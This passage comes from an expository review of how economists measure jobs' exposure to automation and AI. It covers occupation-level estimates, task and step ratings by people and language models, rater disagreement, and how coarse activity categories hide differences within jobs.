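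One argument is that worker-level estimates may be too low for the long run because firms can change the work. Even if tasks vary between workers today, a firm that wants to use a new machine can simplify and standardize the work to suit it. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. A survey of current tasks can't capture this kind of change.

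Finally, Frey and Osborne defended their model as the more accurate one because it was better at predicting labels hidden from it. It did predict them better, but the hidden labels came from the same 70 occupations, which they had picked because they were sure about them. A model can do very well on clear cases and still be too confident about the other 632 occupations. The labels also describe whole occupations, so this test doesn't measure differences between workers. In one case, the model rated waiters as automatable even though the experts had labelled them non-automatable. Osborne and Frey think the opening of a restaurant chain without waiters in 2016 proved the model right. One chain is weak evidence, and only 18% of the Austrian experts in Lorenz and colleagues' survey expected technology to take over much of a waiter's work.

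### What happened to the high-risk occupations

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD examined employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all of them, and it grew more in the countries that had faced a higher automation risk in 2012. Within countries, however, employment grew about 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones.

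Slower employment growth in high-risk occupations is some evidence that the scores ranked occupations sensibly, although machines need not have caused it. It does little to settle the dispute about the headline figures, because one would expect it whether 47% or 9% of jobs were at risk. Employment counts also miss changes within jobs, which have been large in the past. Arntz and colleagues' 2019 paper cites research on Germany between 1979 and 1999, when computers took over much routine office work. The research found that nearly all of the decline in routine cognitive tasks came from people in the same occupations spending their time on other things, and less than 1% came from shrinking occupations.

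### What the estimates assume about machines

Nedelkoska and Quintini used the hand labels from Oxford, and Arntz and colleagues used the scores that Frey and Osborne had derived from those labels. The worker surveys added detail about people but no new information about what machines can do.

Frey and Osborne's assumptions about machines are now outdated. They thought occupations requiring a lot of creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated in the following decades, and gave the work of mathematicians as an example. They noted that computers struggled even with text conversation, since chat programs kept failing to pass for human in an annual contest. Language models have since reversed much of the ranking of which work looks most exposed.

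Arntz and colleagues' regression contains the same assumptions because it was fitted to the same scores. More time spent programming or writing articles lowers a worker's predicted risk, and more time spent selling raises it. Applied today, the regression would give a lower predicted risk for a person who mostly writes software than for an otherwise similar person who mostly sells to customers.

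## Ratings of the tasks within one job

Researchers can measure differences within a job more directly by rating its tasks one at a time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock did this in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (2018), when machine learning mostly meant programs trained to make predictions from data. They asked online crowd workers to rate O*NET's detailed work activities, on a five-point scale, against statements about what makes a task suitable for machine learning. For example, a task is more suitable if its inputs and outputs are well defined and there is a lot of digital data to learn from, and less suitable if it requires long chains of reasoning or physical dexterity.

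They used these ratings to calculate scores for 18,156 tasks. Most occupations had some tasks that suited machine learning, but few if any consisted only of such tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms would usually have to reorganize jobs to benefit much from the technology. Researchers still use the scores. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) includes them among its seven exposure models.

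Almost no occupation was fully automatable, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds that tasks within a job differ. If a machine had an 80% chance of being able to do each task, independently of the others, it could do every task in only about 1% of occupations with twenty tasks. To learn how much tasks differ, one has to measure the spread of their scores.

### 2.7 million tasks from Civil Service adverts

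The most detailed measurement of this kind is in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (current version August 2026), by Andrew Ledingham, Michael Hollins and colleagues. They collected 283,484 job adverts that 83 UK government departments posted between 2018 and 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted 2.7 million tasks from the adverts and scored each one. Seven models from other developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, then scored the same tasks.

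The scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measure automation potential, the share of a task's substance that current AI systems could do. At 0.1 or 0.2, a person does the real work and AI helps with background preparation. At 0.5 or 0.6, the person and AI share the work about equally. At 0.9 or above, AI does the task from start to finish and a person spot-checks the result. Each model had to write a sentence of reasoning before giving its score.

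Ledingham and colleagues averaged the eight scores for each task. When they calculated a role's average and spread, they gave more weight to tasks near the top of the advert. They also weighted the adverts to match the actual workforce by department, grade and profession. The average role scored 0.36. The table splits the variance using the earlier rule for groups, treating each advert as one role.

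| Differences between | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the same role | 65.3% |
| Roles with the same department, profession and grade | 21.3% |
| Departments, for the same profession and grade | 9.4% |
| Combinations of profession and grade | 4.0% |

A manager who knew only that someone was a mid-grade policy official could tell very little about how much of the work AI could do. But the 4.0% figure probably understates how informative job categories are, because the Civil Service has only about thirty professions, and one of them, Operational Delivery, has more than half the staff. A finer classification such as O*NET's would presumably explain more, as it did with the 2023 human ratings.

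The total variance is also fairly small, at 0.0221. Of this, 0.0145 lies within roles, a standard deviation of 0.12, so a typical task is only a little more than one step on the scale from its role's average. The variance in the 2023 ratings had a similar split, but the standard deviation among all tasks was much larger, at 0.37, at least partly because raters could choose only 0, ½ or 1.

### Economists, HR managers and lawyers

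Ledingham and colleagues compared their adverts for three professions with two standard task lists, from O*NET and the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08). The ISCO list for economists has 12 tasks and also covers econometricians and economic advisers, while the Civil Service had 2,818 separate economist adverts with 24,048 tasks. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation among tasks in brackets. For the adverts, both figures are averages over the individual roles.

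| Occupation | Civil Service adverts | O*NET list | ISCO-08 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.61 (0.07) |
| HR managers | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.32 (0.13) | 0.40 (0.11) |
| Lawyers | 0.36 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.17) |

Economists look much more automatable on either standard list than in the adverts. The averages are fairly close for HR managers and lawyers. The adverts cover only one employer, the government, so some of the gap for economists may exist because government economists do different work from economists elsewhere.

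The ISCO list for economists has less spread among tasks than the typical advert does, but both lists for lawyers have more, so the standard lists don't consistently understate the spread. They also can't show how one lawyer's job differs from another's, because all 3,770 legal roles would get the same list and score.

### Does the wording of adverts create the spread?

Ledingham and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.14) between the number of tasks in a job advert and the variance of those tasks' scores. The number of tasks explains about 2% of the differences in variance between roles, so longer adverts are not the main reason some jobs appear more varied than others.

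This check doesn't cover how finely the model divides an advert of a given length. In a sample of 200 job descriptions, a language model extracted an average of 12 tasks per description and a human reviewer extracted 8. In one advert for a senior project manager, the reviewer found two tasks and the model found four, including "Play a key role in project governance". Dividing work more finely usually increases the spread of scores within a role, because a combined task's score averages over its parts. The 65.3% therefore depends partly on what counts as one task.

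Adverts are also meant to attract applicants, and in the experience of Ledingham and colleagues, Civil Service adverts tend to leave out routine administration. AI could probably do more of this work than of the tasks the adverts list. If so, the real jobs have higher average scores than the adverts suggest, and their tasks' scores may vary more.

### How much of the spread is rating error

The most serious objection is that some of the 65.3% may be random rating error, which looks just like real differences between tasks.

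We can work out how much this matters. Write each score as the true value plus a random error with variance s, independent between tasks. Some of the error carries over into the role's average, and the rest shows up as spread within the role. With weights t₁, …, tₙ on the tasks,

error counted within roles = s × (1 − Σ t_k²)

error counted between roles = s × Σ t_k²

For a typical advert with eight tasks, the weights in the Civil Service study make Σ t_k² about 0.17. So if every task in every role had the same true score, and ratings differed only because of errors, 83% of the variance would still lie within roles. We therefore need to know how large the errors are before we can treat a within-role share of 65% as evidence that jobs contain varied tasks.

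Averaging over eight models should make the errors in the scores much smaller. The variance of a single model's scores is about 0.032 on average, and the variance of the eight-model averages is about 0.026. If the models' errors are independent, averaging removes seven eighths of the error variance, so the error variance is about 0.007 for one model and 0.001 for the average of eight. Removing the remaining error from the Civil Service figures lowers the share of variance within roles by less than one percentage point. With only one model, error would have raised the share to about 69%.

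However, the models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. All eight models received the same short task description and rubric, and much of their training text was the same. If they all make the same error on a task, averaging their ratings doesn't remove it.

Comparing the models' scores with people's gives some idea of how large the shared errors are. Fifteen reviewers who develop and evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 tasks from 10 roles. Their average score for each task correlated at 0.894 with the eight-model average, so the two share about 80% of their variance. Even if the other 20% were all random error in the models' scores, about 61% of the remaining variance would still be within roles. That share would fall to half only if errors made up nearly half of the total variance.

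Most of the 65.3% seems to be real, or at least to reflect differences that people see too. But the human check is small, and the reviewers were experts on AI tools who used the models' rubric. Civil servants who hold these jobs might disagree with both the reviewers and the models.

The human reviewers' agreement was only 0.361 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The eight models' agreement was 0.673. On average, one reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.664 with the consensus, so in a study with one human rater per task, a rater's quirks could easily look like differences between tasks within a job.

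### One rubric, very different answers

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found much larger disagreements between models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*. They gave the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, with identical task descriptions. As noted earlier, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Agreement between raters was as low as 57%.

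*Should AI Be Measuring AI*, a Northwestern University news article about the work, reports that the share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed to AI ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. The models differed even more on the share of occupations at high risk, which ranged from 3% to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

The eight models in the Civil Service study were much closer together. Their average scores ran from 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.44 for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, a factor of 1.6. One likely reason they were closer is the scale. The 2023 rubric classifies tasks by whether AI could halve the time they take, so two models that estimate savings of 45% and 55% can put the same task in different classes. On an eleven-point scale, a small disagreement usually produces only a small difference in scores.

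These disagreements also affect estimates of employment changes. Yin and colleagues estimated how employment changed in more exposed groups compared with less exposed ones, using each rater's scores separately. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold. For counties, the estimate ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to an insignificant rise, depending on the rater.

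Differences between two models' scores can change the measured spread within a job only if they vary from task to task. If one model scores every task 0.1 higher than the other, the job's average exposure differs but the spread is the same. When the gap varies by task, the scores can also differ on which parts of the job AI could do.

There is some evidence of disagreement about particular tasks. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), three other models rated 17,951 O*NET tasks on whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (trial and error with feedback). Each model's occupation scores had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the 2023 scores. Leaving out the tasks that each model had ruled out as physical reduced the correlations to between 0.38 and 0.43.

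Some of that fall is expected, because the two measures capture different things. But it suggests that the high correlation comes largely from separating physical work from desk work, which most raters can do. An occupation average is probably good enough to tell a roofer from an accountant, but it is much less reliable for comparing two office jobs. Scores for individual tasks within an office job may be even less reliable.

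The jobs that models disagree about most are also likely to be ones where an average hides large differences between tasks. Lund and colleagues report that the models in Yin and colleagues' replication differed most on supervisory jobs and on jobs that combine mental and physical work. They think this is because lists of separate tasks poorly describe jobs that depend on judgment and relationships.

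In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin argues that the differences between models may come from an ambiguous question rather than from noise. People use "exposure" to mean that AI could do some of the tasks, that it could do most of them, that productivity will rise, or that jobs will disappear. Raters who interpret the word differently can give different reasonable answers, and averaging those answers will not show which meaning the reader had in mind.

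### What an ensemble of raters can and cannot fix

Researchers often respond to unreliable raters by using more of them, which works well for errors peculiar to one model. In the Civil Service study, individual models' ratings had correlations of 0.676 to 0.874 with the human average, while the average of all eight models' ratings had a correlation of 0.894. When Ledingham and colleagues repeatedly split the fifteen reviewers into two groups, the models' average correlated with the group of seven almost as well as the group of eight did (0.87 compared with 0.89).

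An average can be misleading when the raters split into two groups. For the Civil Service task of photocopying and scanning documents, three models gave a score of 0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 0.1, because somebody has to handle the paper. The other four gave scores between 0.6 and 1, mostly on the grounds that software can do the work. The average of 0.44 suggests that AI could do about half of the task, but none of the eight models gave a score near that. The largest disagreements were mostly about clerical tasks like this one in junior roles. Averaging moves the scores for such tasks toward the middle and can hide real differences between tasks within those jobs.

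Adding models also doesn't correct a badly worded question, because every model gets the same wording. In a test on 5,623 tasks, Ledingham and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same prompt twice, and about 95% of the scores stayed within 0.1. When they removed the numerical bands from the rubric, scores fell by 13% on average and 64% of tasks got a lower score.

The average score also depends on which models are in the ensemble. Without Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average task score in the Civil Service data would rise only slightly, from about 0.39 to 0.41. But an ensemble of three or four models that score tasks as low as Claude does would have produced much lower estimates of automation potential.

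Finally, AI changes faster than the ratings do. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), on an index of British jobs, treats mixing model generations as a source of error separate from the choice of model. Ledingham and colleagues tested this by rescoring 10,000 adverts with earlier versions of two of their models. The older versions gave scores about 0.1 lower and ranked roles differently. The correlations between old and new versions were only 0.54 and 0.36, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. The published scores describe the AI systems of late 2025 and early 2026, so they are probably already too low.

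### How much credit to give software that does not exist yet

A coarse scale can hide differences between tasks even when the raters agree. In the 2023 ratings, two lawyers' tasks, "Present and summarize cases to judges and juries" and preparing legal briefs, both score ½ because AI is rated as needing added software to help with them. The usage-adjusted index of Mouchel and colleagues scores the first 0 and the second 1. Both pairs of scores average ½, but only the newer pair shows that AI could greatly speed up preparing briefs and not presenting cases.

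Of the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as needing added software, the adjusted index moved 41% to no exposure and 18% to direct exposure, and left 41% in the middle. GPT-4 had put 41% of all tasks in the middle exposure classes, which also include tasks that need image capabilities. Each of Mouchel and colleagues' seven models put 12% to 24% there, and six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

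As a result, the weight given to the middle classes determines which index looks more alarming. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight on tasks that need added software or image capabilities | 2023 scores | Newer models, unadjusted | Newer models, adjusted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
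| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The weight affects which workers count as exposed, as well as how many. At the usual weight of ½, the adjusted index and the 2023 scores rank occupations in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation drops to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts. Some occupations' scores change greatly even at ½. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

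Data cannot settle which weight to use, but the choice matters less with the newer ratings. Giving the disputed classes full credit instead of none multiplies the count of exposed workers by about 13 with the 2023 scores but by about 5 with the adjusted index, because the newer models put fewer tasks in those classes.

The information in the prompt also had a large effect. Mouchel and colleagues ran each model with and without recent news and research passages, survey data on working conditions, and instructions to label a task by its most time-consuming part. On the unadjusted index, 69.0 million workers scored above 0.5 without this material and 39.0 million with it. They added everything at once, so we can't tell which part caused the drop.

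There are three reasons to be careful with the individual scores. Mouchel and colleagues took one answer per model for each task, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. They used fairly small models to judge what much larger systems can do. They also had no reliable human check. During development they asked people and other models to choose between their labels and the older ones, but they didn't use the results as evidence because they had picked tasks that favored their own labels.

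Still, the finer scores seem to contain some information about tasks. Among the tasks that the 2023 ratings class as feasible for AI, the 2023 scores barely beat chance at identifying which ones people use Claude for, with an AUC of 0.54, while the newer scores reach 0.64 to 0.67. Scores of zero are less reliable, since the adjusted index gives zero exposure to 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use, including critical care nurses' task of documenting patients' medical histories.

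The adjustment to Claude usage also concentrated the ensemble's weight on one model. Mouchel and colleagues chose the weights that best matched the usage records, and 92% of the tasks had no recorded use. This favored Qwen3, the model that gave the lowest scores. It got 51% of the weight, while two of the seven models got none.

Adjusting the index also moved exposure toward better-paid workers. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% under the 2023 scores to 0.5% under the adjusted index, while the share among the highest-paid fifth rises from 34% to 38%. If officials used the adjusted index with this cutoff to decide who gets retraining, almost nobody in the lowest-paid fifth would qualify.

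## Differences inside a single work activity

Many studies score work activities instead of tasks. Rating 2,087 detailed activities takes less work than rating nearly 19,000 tasks, and some data are already sorted by activity. Researchers then average the activity scores into occupation scores, much as they do with task scores. But one activity can cover tasks from many occupations, and AI may do some of those tasks well and be no help with others.

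### How an activity gets a score

A researcher can rate every task linked to an activity and average the ratings. Alternatively, a rater can score the activity directly from its title, and every linked task then gets that score.

The O*NET activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cage workers cashing checks and online merchants e-mailing confirmations. Under the 2023 definitions of exposure, a rater who looked at the tasks would plausibly give the e-mails a 1 and the checks a 0. A rater who saw only the activity's title might decide that AI with added software could speed up transactions, and give the activity ½. The table compares the results for the two tasks, using these illustrative ratings.

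| | Rating each task | Rating the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Online merchant e-mails a confirmation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cage worker cashes a check | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0 |

The averages are the same, but the second method makes the two tasks look identical. It would give a standard deviation of zero for any activity, so the zero here provides no information about the tasks.

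The human ratings behind the 2023 scores were based partly on activities, and the 2018 machine learning scores of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock were based entirely on them. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, the 2018 occupation scores ranged only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Giving unlike tasks the same score probably explains only part of this narrow range, because each activity's rating was already an average over 23 criteria.

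Activity titles also leave out much of what tasks involve. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), which preceded their exposure index paper, lists some tasks next to their activities. One task for psychology professors includes both assessing clients' problems and conducting psychotherapy, but its listed activity, "Evaluate patient functioning, capabilities, or health", covers only the assessment. A rater who saw only the activity would not consider whether AI could conduct psychotherapy.

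In other activities, the average score hides little difference between tasks. Baristas' task of slicing fruit and vegetables falls under "Cut cooked or raw foods", and a chatbot doesn't help with cutting food in any occupation.

Short task descriptions can also make ratings unstable. In the same paper, when a model classified tasks without any supporting evidence, more than 20% of the labels changed after the researchers changed only the setting that controls how random its answers are. When they gave the models news articles, research abstracts and survey data about the occupation, fewer than 1.6% changed. So if a researcher rates the tasks in an activity from their descriptions alone, some of the differences between the ratings will be noise.

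### Scoring occupations from 41 general activities

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, by Jennifer Steele and Isabella Cruz, shows the effect of very coarse activities most clearly. They built two exposure scores for each occupation and averaged them. One used records of Claude use, which were available by task, and the other used records of ChatGPT use at work, which OpenAI had published only for the 41 general activities.

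In both cases, Steele and Cruz assumed that the more people used AI for a kind of work, the more of that work it could do. They gave the most heavily used tasks an automation potential of 80% and tasks with no recorded use 5%. They lowered the figure to 40% for some heavily used tasks in which people mostly worked together with Claude. For general activities, they used a lower scale, from 30% down to 5%, because those categories are less precise.

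| | Claude, by task | ChatGPT, by general activity |
|---|---|---|
| Units scored | 17,659 tasks | 41 activities |
| Highest and lowest score for a unit | 80% and 5% | 30% and 5% |
| Average occupation score | 14.5% | 32.7% |
| Range of occupation scores | 5% to 62% | 27% to 40% |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 points | 2.2 points |

Some of the narrowing comes from the scale. Scores span 75 points for tasks and 25 for activities, which by itself would cut the standard deviation to a third.

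The reported activity figures can't be plain weighted averages, because no average of scores between 5% and 30% can reach 40%. They fit the calculation that Steele and Cruz describe, in which an occupation's weights add up to 100 and the weighted scores are averaged over the 41 activities. This makes every result about 2.4 times (100/41) the plain weighted average. Without this factor, the occupation scores would run from about 11% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

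If the activity scores had also run from 5% to 80%, their standard deviation would have been about 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points. This is close to the reported 2.2 because the lower scale and the extra factor nearly cancel. It is still only a quarter of the 10.8 points for tasks, so the scaling explains very little of the difference between the two reported figures.

Most of the rest probably comes from the activities themselves. A task-based score averages over an occupation's own tasks. An activity-based score averages the same 41 activity scores for every occupation and changes only the weights. O*NET rates the importance of each general activity from 1 to 5, so even an unimportant activity gets some weight.

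Suppose one occupation has an importance rating of 4 for the twelve activities with the most ChatGPT use and 2 for the other 29, while a second occupation has the reverse. The first twelve activities average 25% on Steele and Cruz's scale, and the others average between 7% and 8%. The first occupation then scores about 15% and the second about 11%, although opposite sets of activities matter most in each.

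People use Claude and ChatGPT for different things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarse categories. Steele and Cruz say their tests on the Claude data alone also gave different results for tasks and general activities, but they give no figures.

The ChatGPT half of the average adds between 13 and 20 points to every occupation's final score, while the Claude half adds between 2 and 31, so the ranking of occupations depends mostly on Claude use. ChatGPT use accounts for most of the overall level of the scores. When an occupation is listed as 20% exposed, most of that figure comes from the ChatGPT half, which varies little between occupations.

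### Splitting activities into steps

*The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) divides detailed activities into much smaller pieces. Its opening example is a plumber repairing a burst pipe, who takes the request, notes the address and symptoms, chooses tools, travels to the house, reassures the customer, finds the leak, cuts out the damaged section, fits and seals a new one, tests it, collects payment and files a record. No AI system on the market can crawl under the sink, but a language model can already handle the scheduling message, the conversation with the customer and the invoice.

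To find steps like these for all kinds of work, Gao and Huang used language models:

1. Four openly available models each drafted a list of 5 to 12 steps for an activity. Each model then read all four drafts, wrote an improved version, and voted for the best of the improved versions.
2. Where at least three models agreed, Gao and Huang accepted the list. This settled 1,564 activities. Three stronger models settled another 397 by majority vote, and the researchers dropped the remaining 126.
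3. The 1,961 remaining activities had 15,817 steps, about eight each. A program converted the text of each step into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and grouped the steps that lay close together.
4. Gao and Huang merged the resulting 35 clusters into seven groups, such as planning and design or physical work with tools. They assigned each activity to the group that contained the most of its steps, and compared the groups' average exposure scores.

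About 36% of the steps did not fit any cluster. These are mostly generic steps, like reviewing, documenting and following up, and Gao and Huang treated them as a separate group.

The exposure scores came from an earlier index of theirs, in which language models rated each whole activity for how well AI could do it and how risky it would be for a business to use AI for it. The possible scores were 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and a high risk could bring the score down to 0 even if AI could do the activity well.

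Activities that consist mainly of physical work with tools averaged 0.054, and planning and design activities averaged 0.499. The averages of the other six groups were all within about 0.11 of each other. Even random groups would have somewhat different averages, so Gao and Huang shuffled the activities into random groups of the same sizes 20,000 times. In those shuffles, the gap between the highest and lowest group averaged 0.074 and never reached the observed 0.445.

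The steps in the group that Gao and Huang called "diagnostic analysis" use similar words, such as "inspect", "examine" and "review", and the group's average AI exposure score was unremarkable. When they divided all the steps into twelve groups instead of seven, this group split into three parts. The part about monitoring physical equipment averaged 0.031 and the part about analyzing data averaged 0.604, a wider gap than the expected one between physical work and planning.

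Scoring "inspecting things" as one kind of work would hide this difference. Gao and Huang grouped work by its wording, so their groups may hide similar differences.

The size of the difference depends on the ratings used. Averaging GPT-4's 2023 ratings of each activity's tasks gives a gap of 0.33 between equipment monitoring and data analysis, instead of 0.57. Across all activities, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.635. They have the same kinds of work at the extremes, but often differ on a particular activity.

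### How the extremes changed places

Gao and Huang also compared their groups with Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities, which they carried over from occupations to their activities. The table shows five of the nine groups in that comparison. Splitting the diagnostic group moved some activities between groups, so the averages differ slightly from those above.

| Group of activities | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | GPT-4 task ratings, 2023 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
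|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Diagnostic: monitoring equipment | 0.654 | 0.214 | 0.035 |
| Diagnostic: patrolling | 0.388 | 0.357 | 0.132 |
| Diagnostic: analyzing data | 0.340 | 0.543 | 0.601 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.504 |

In 2013, physical work with tools had the highest exposure score and planning the lowest. By 2026, monitoring equipment and physical work had the lowest scores, and analyzing data and planning had the highest. Someone who used the 2013 ranking to choose a career might have moved into the work that now looks most exposed.

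Part of the reversal comes from different definitions, as Gao and Huang acknowledge. Frey and Osborne included robots, while the newer scores cover generative AI, and some of them rate physical tasks as unexposed by design. The reversal also applies only to the extremes. Across nearly 2,000 individual activities, the 2013 scores and the 2026 index have a rank correlation of −0.12, so the two rankings are nearly unrelated.

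Changes in O*NET don't seem to be the cause. When Gao and Huang repeated the exercise using the 2014 links between occupations and activities, the activities' 2013 scores barely changed.

Gao and Huang conclude that the structure of work is a better basis for forecasts than any ranking of exposure. They seem right that rankings are unreliable, since a good robot hand could reverse the order again. It is less clear that the structure they found will last, because they measured it only once, with the language models of 2026.

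### What the steps leave out

Gao and Huang gave exposure scores to whole activities, not to the steps within them. Their figures therefore show differences between activities, and any differences within a single activity are inferred.

One could try to estimate the spread among an activity's steps from another part of their analysis, in which a program labelled each step by the kind of ability it takes. Activities made up mostly of language steps averaged 0.427 on their index, and those made up mostly of bodily steps averaged 0.060. If each step scored the average for its type, an activity with equal numbers of both would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The real figure is probably larger, because the two averages come from whole activities that already mix several types of step.

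The labels are also fairly noisy. Three people labelled 150 steps without knowing the program's answers. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their kappa with the program was only 0.63, and the program matched the majority's answer for 74% of the steps. Gao and Huang therefore trust the labels for large groups but not for single steps.

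The same people gave the lists of steps average marks above 4.6 out of 5 for completeness, faithfulness and level of detail. But they noticed that for activities that begin with "plan", "direct" or "assess", the models tended to list the steps of carrying out the work as well. This could make a planning activity look more varied than it is.

No workers took part, so the lists reflect how people describe the work. Gao and Huang think they underrepresent things like emotional labor and constant vigilance.

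Finally, the steps are not weighted by how long they take. In the plumber example, AI could plausibly do four of the eleven steps: taking the request, noting the address and symptoms, collecting payment and filing the record. Those are 36% of the steps, but if they take 12 minutes of a two-hour job, they account for 10% of the time.

The same problem affects Gao and Huang's hypothesis that AI could take over the generic steps, which make up about a third of the steps in the average occupation. Those steps could take much more or much less than a third of the working hours.

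Time weights can matter a lot even for whole tasks. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), the exposed tasks of forest and conservation workers include tallying the trees they examine. These workers spend much more time operating bulldozers, cutting trees and maintaining campsites, which AI does little to help with. The researchers estimate about 4% of the workers' time is exposed.

### Rating the steps themselves

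Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored the pieces of tasks rather than of work activities. In their example, a tax preparer's task of preparing returns involves gathering and reviewing the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the return for submission.

A language model split each of 19,281 O*NET tasks into three to six subtasks, 99,157 in all, and estimated each subtask's share of the task's time. Three models from different companies then assessed how much of each subtask's time AI could save, whether AI could complete it to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage, for example because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. The researchers averaged the answers into one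 score per task, weighting each subtask by its share of the time.

Because it uses separate ratings and time shares, this method avoids two of the main weaknesses of Gao and Huang's. The three models also agreed well about which tasks were more exposed, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 for task scores, though their overall levels of exposure differed. However, one model estimated all the time shares, so if it underestimates how long tax preparers spend talking to clients, the error will affect all three raters' scores.

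Dominski and colleagues also scored each task as a whole. These scores were lower and coarser than the step-based ones, but they ranked the tasks similarly and matched workers' reported use of AI almost as well. This is good evidence that splitting tasks into steps adds little for a researcher who only wants to rank tasks or occupations.

Someone who wants to know what AI could do without a person may gain more from separate scores for each step. Authorizing a tax return probably takes a minute or two, so it has almost no weight in a time-weighted average. But if the law requires a person to authorize the return, AI can't complete the task alone, however well it does the rest.

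### Labelling a task by its longest step

For their exposure index, Mouchel and colleagues instead used models to assign an exposure class to each part of a task, and based the class of the whole task on the part or parts that take most of the worker's time.

For example, postsecondary chemistry teachers have a task of preparing and delivering lectures. Suppose one lecture takes 100 minutes of work, divided as follows.

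| Step | Minutes | Could AI halve the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Write an outline | 15 | Yes |
| Make slides | 15 | Yes |
| Write practice questions | 10 | Yes |
| Deliver the lecture | 60 | No |

A simple average over the steps gives a score of 0.75, because AI could speed up three of the four. Weighting the steps by time gives 0.4. The longest-step rule gives 0, because delivering the lecture takes most of the time and is the one step AI could not speed up.

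The score of 0 is correct by the usual definition of exposure, which requires AI to halve the time for the whole task. Even if AI did all the preparation instantly, the teacher would save only 40 minutes out of 100. But a teacher who gives three lectures a week would surely notice saving even 20 minutes on each, and the score does not reflect that saving.

The real scores for this task differ in a similar way. GPT-4 had rated it as needing added software, which scores ½. The simple average across Mouchel and colleagues' seven models is 0.29, which would result if, for example, two models rated the task directly exposed and five rated it unexposed. Its score on their usage-adjusted index is 0.00, although the usage records show people using Claude for it.

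The rule can also overstate exposure. Suppose preparation takes 60 minutes and delivery 40. Preparation is now the longest step, so it determines the label, and the score could rise from 0 to 1. But if AI halves the preparation time, the teacher saves only 30 minutes out of 100. To halve the total, AI would have to cut preparation from 60 minutes to 10. The models' instructions included both the halving test and the longest-step rule, so a model could reasonably have given either score.

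If AI saves a fraction s of the time on a step that takes up a share p of a task's time, it saves p × s of the task's total time. To halve the total through this step alone, s must be at least 1/(2p). For example, if the step takes 80% of the total time, AI has to cut the time spent on that step by 62.5%. If the step takes less than half of the total time, even eliminating it would not halve the total.

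Some of the models' reasoning shows how the rule hides parts of a task. One model labeled software developers' whole task of modifying existing programs as directly exposed because it estimated that writing and restructuring code took the most time. Its reasoning also listed diagnosing complex errors as work that might still need human expertise. The same model put sales managers' task of monitoring customer preferences in the added-software class because it rated combining data from the company's internal systems as the main obstacle, although it classified collecting survey data as something AI could do without added software.

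In each case the model estimated which part takes longest, and nobody timed developers or sales managers to check. These estimates matter most for tasks with two or three parts of similar length, because a small error can change the label of the whole task.

The rule probably explains why the adjusted index gives some tasks a zero although people use Claude for them. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the most heavily used of these tasks tend to involve some writing or record-keeping, but the main obstacle is in another part of the work. All seven models had given a zero to only 46 of the 304 tasks. One of the 46 is statistical assistants' task of interviewing people and keeping track of their answers. AI can help a lot with the record-keeping but not much with the interview. A zero here means that AI can't halve the time for the whole task, though it may still help with part of it.

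### How finely should researchers divide work?

If averages over activities hide differences between tasks, and averages over tasks hide differences between steps, then the score for a single step could hide differences too. For example, the step "talk to the client" might include both asking for a missing receipt and explaining why the client owes a large sum. A natural smallest unit of work would help, but the research so far doesn't suggest one.

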